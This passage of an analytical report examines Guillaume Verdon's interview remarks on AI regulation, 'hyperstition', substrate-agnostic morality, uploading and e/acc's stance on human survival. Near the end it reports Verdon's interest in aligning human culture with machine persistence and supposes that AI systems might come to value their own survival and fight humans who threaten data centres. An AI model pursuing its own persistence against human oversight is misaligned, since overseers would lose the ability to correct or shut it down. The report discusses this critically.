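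Markets make that trade all the time. A shareholder in a limited company can lose the money she put in and no more, but there is no ceiling on what she can gain. Lawmakers removed one tail of the distribution on purpose and left the other alone, and investment flourished. (Some of the loss falls on the company's creditors, so the protection isn't free.)

Verdon's better argument is that nobody can tell in advance which experiments will turn out badly. This is often true, but he had said in the February 2024 Space that research on new COVID variants was "all downside". If he can recognise research with a large downside and little upside, a regulator can too, at least sometimes.

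He argued that worrying about AI danger causes it. He called this "hyperstition", a term from Nick Land's circle for an idea that makes itself come true. People steer towards what they think about, he said, so those obsessed with AI doom make it more likely, and the chance would fall if they stopped. There is some truth in this. He and Greer agreed that people who feared superhuman AI had helped make building it look exciting, and so had unintentionally pushed the technology forward.

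But in the same interview Verdon also imagined two versions of Earth. In one, progress keeps accelerating, and people live very long lives, settle Mars and deflect an incoming asteroid. In the other, a world government takes over the leading laboratories, denies the public access to AI and uses its own system to control the population. Progress stalls, and people persuade themselves that asteroids aren't a problem until one wipes them out. They die because they refused to think about a danger. Verdon might say that our beliefs don't affect an asteroid but do shape the AI we build. This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't rule out the kind of worrying that aircraft designers do when they plan for crashes, which has helped make flying very safe.

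The asteroid story is still among the most human-centred things he said. He treats human extinction as a plain disaster and presents acceleration as the way to prevent it. The story is a strong argument against a regime that stifles progress for good, but a weak one against a pause. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in a hundred million years, so waiting a century would add a risk of about one in a million.

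Greer also asked whether Verdon would want China to pause work on the most advanced AI if the United States did. Verdon replied that even if both countries signed a deal, they would secretly carry on. He didn't say whether he would want China to pause.

### Agreeing with the host

In the 2023 Space, Andreessen had defined e/acc as more growth for the sake of human welfare, and Beff Jezos had told him he'd nailed it. Hsu offered his own definition and asked if it was fair. He imagined aliens visiting our part of the galaxy and being impressed that somebody had captured half the Sun's energy and reached the next star. Under his definition, the aim was to score highly on that kind of measure, "quite a different goal than ape happiness", and the machines that did it might have minds very unlike ours.

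"Yeah, totally," said Verdon.

An investor concerned with prosperity and a physicist, Hsu, concerned with energy each defined e/acc in his own terms, and Verdon, its founder, warmly agreed with both. The definitions are compatible only while human welfare and energy use rise together, and Hsu raised his specifically to distinguish welfare from energy use. Verdon's one-word agreements alone would be better evidence of his hosts' views than of his own.

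He added to Hsu's version that "it doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind," because the biological substrate was "totally underexplored". The cleverest people's brains run on about 20 watts, far less than a large AI model needs, and nobody has yet tried to find out how intelligent a brain could be. He said people could settle Mars either by having millions of children there and letting most of them suffer and die until a few were suited to the place, or by engineering the right genes beforehand. He favoured engineering, saying, "If you believe in the biological substrate, then accelerate it."

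This is more favorable to biology than anything in the manifesto. Hsu had co-founded a company that screens embryos and was delighted to hear it, so it may be another case of a guest pleasing his host. But Verdon volunteered the point, and in 2023 he had told Grimes that human augmentation was a massive opportunity. He seems to regard biology as a promising technology. That gives him a reason to keep improving brains as long as they compete well, but it doesn't show that he wants them to survive if they don't.

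Verdon took a similar view of suffering. He said it isn't an objective quantity in physics, and that pain is just a noisy signal that your chances of persisting have fallen. On this view, a broken heart hurts because you are now less likely to pass on your genes. The theory seems to have trouble explaining why an agonising toothache is bad even when it doesn't threaten anyone's survival. One of Hsu's readers objected that the ability to feel pleasure and pain is the essence of consciousness, and asked if machines could feel either. If they can't, Verdon's measure might give a high score to a civilisation in which nobody feels pleasure or pain.

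Elsewhere in the interview his views were human-centred. He wanted everybody to control their own fate and to own an AI that works as an extension of themselves, with a right to computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. He expected AI to give people longer, healthier lives, and he wanted humans and machines to live in symbiosis, with neither a parasite on the other.

Verdon thought that symbiosis would require something of humans. He said he was interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines, as well as aligning machines with human wishes. Present models have little interest in preserving themselves. If that changes, humans who threaten to bomb data centres may bring about the war they fear. Not starting fights with something stronger than you is sensible, but in a real symbiosis each partner supplies something the other needs. Verdon said that people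 currently help by searching for better AI designs, but AI companies are already handing much of that work to AI.

When Greer asked if he would upload himself, Verdon said "Oh, yeah, absolutely." He advises a company that scans brain tissue, which has so far come from flies. He thinks an accurate enough simulation would capture a person, though nobody knows how much detail it would need. He had told Fridman that he was "for death" and did not mention uploading, so this answer was new, and it makes merger sound like a personal hope. He added that he wasn't counting on it and didn't need to live forever. He would leave behind ideas and technology that outlast him, and he said "that brings me peace". At least for himself, he is content with what this report calls legacy survival.

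### The sentence about biology

A copy of the *Notes* manifesto saved from the web in May 2026 still contains the line about having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", along with the passages on posthumanists, zombies and evolutionary forks. Verdon and bayeslord have added no correction. Leaving an old post unchanged is weak evidence that its writer still agrees with every word, but Verdon knows how often critics quote this line and could have disowned it by adding one sentence.

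A month later he came close to repeating it when he recommended a "substrate-agnostic morality" to Hsu. This is the same idea in more careful words, and he presented it as something he had worked out and still believed. He also returned to his astronomy comparison, saying that critics who accuse e/acc of being insufficiently centred on humans are like people yelling at Galileo. He evidently still takes the framework seriously, since he told Hsu that he was working with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston to turn it into peer-reviewed papers.

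On regulation, however, he told Greer, "I think my views have evolved." He said he used to want pure decentralisation but now thought some balance with central government was important. He could imagine a few broad rules for AI, although he opposed all the current proposals.

Bayeslord seems to have said very little about human survival since 2023. On 30 December 2025, Doom Debates released a debate between both founders and the AI critic Liron Shapira, but it was recorded in September 2023, when the founders were still anonymous. One chapter is called "Galactic Resources vs. Human Extermination". Another concerns a 5% chance of doom by GPT-5, which had been available for months when the episode came out.
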